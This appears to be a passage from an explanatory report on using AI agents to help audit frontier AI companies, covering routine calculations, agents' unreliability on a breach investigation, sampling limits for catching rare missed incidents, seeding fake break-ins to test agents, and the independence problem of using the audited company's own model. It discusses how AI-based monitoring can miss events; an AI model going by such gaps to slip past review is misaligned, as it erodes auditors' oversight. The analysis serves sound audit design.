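Routine calculations are the easiest part of an audit to automate. Software can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratios in seconds, and an auditor can check the arithmetic on a small sample. An AI agent can also compare every promise in a safety framework with the test records and list any that have no matching record, so that a person can look into them. The agent's mistakes are fairly easy to find in these cases because somebody can check its answer against a document.

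The evidence on harder analysis is less encouraging. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they found their AI agents often unreliable. That was only one investigation, but it was close to the work that frontier auditors will have to do, with unfamiliar systems, incomplete records and no known answers to check their findings against.

Claude reviewed Anthropic's transcripts and found no serious incidents beyond the four already known. That could mean there were only four, or that the review missed another.

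Checking a sample of an agent's work can miss serious events when they are rare. Suppose auditors reread 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts that an agent had cleared and found no mistakes. They could be 95 per cent confident that the agent was wrong about no more than about 0.1 per cent of the transcripts it cleared, but in a set of 9.2 million that could still be about 9,200. Auditors can also plant invented break-ins among the records. If the agent finds 45 out of 50, it has missed 10 per cent, and it might miss a larger share of real break-ins if those are less obvious.

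The choice of agent can also affect the auditor's independence. An auditor who uses Claude to examine Anthropic relies on the audited company for a tool that influences what the auditor sees. A competitor's model would avoid this, but Anthropic would have good reason to object to sending its secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model on the auditor's own secure computers would solve both problems, though it may be less capable.

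Agents could still reduce the number of people needed. Suppose assessors spend half their time reading records and running standard tests, agents can do 80 per cent of that work, and checking the agents' work uses up a quarter of the time saved. Each assessor would then save 30 per cent of their time, and the 36 full-time places would fall to about 25. The remaining work would mostly be interviews, new tests and judgements about evidence, so a higher proportion of assessors would need to be experts.

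Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report, so a person will still have to answer for whatever the AI agents missed. Junior auditors have traditionally learned to recognise a suspicious record by reading hundreds of ordinary ones, and firms that give all of that reading to agents will have to find another way to teach this skill.
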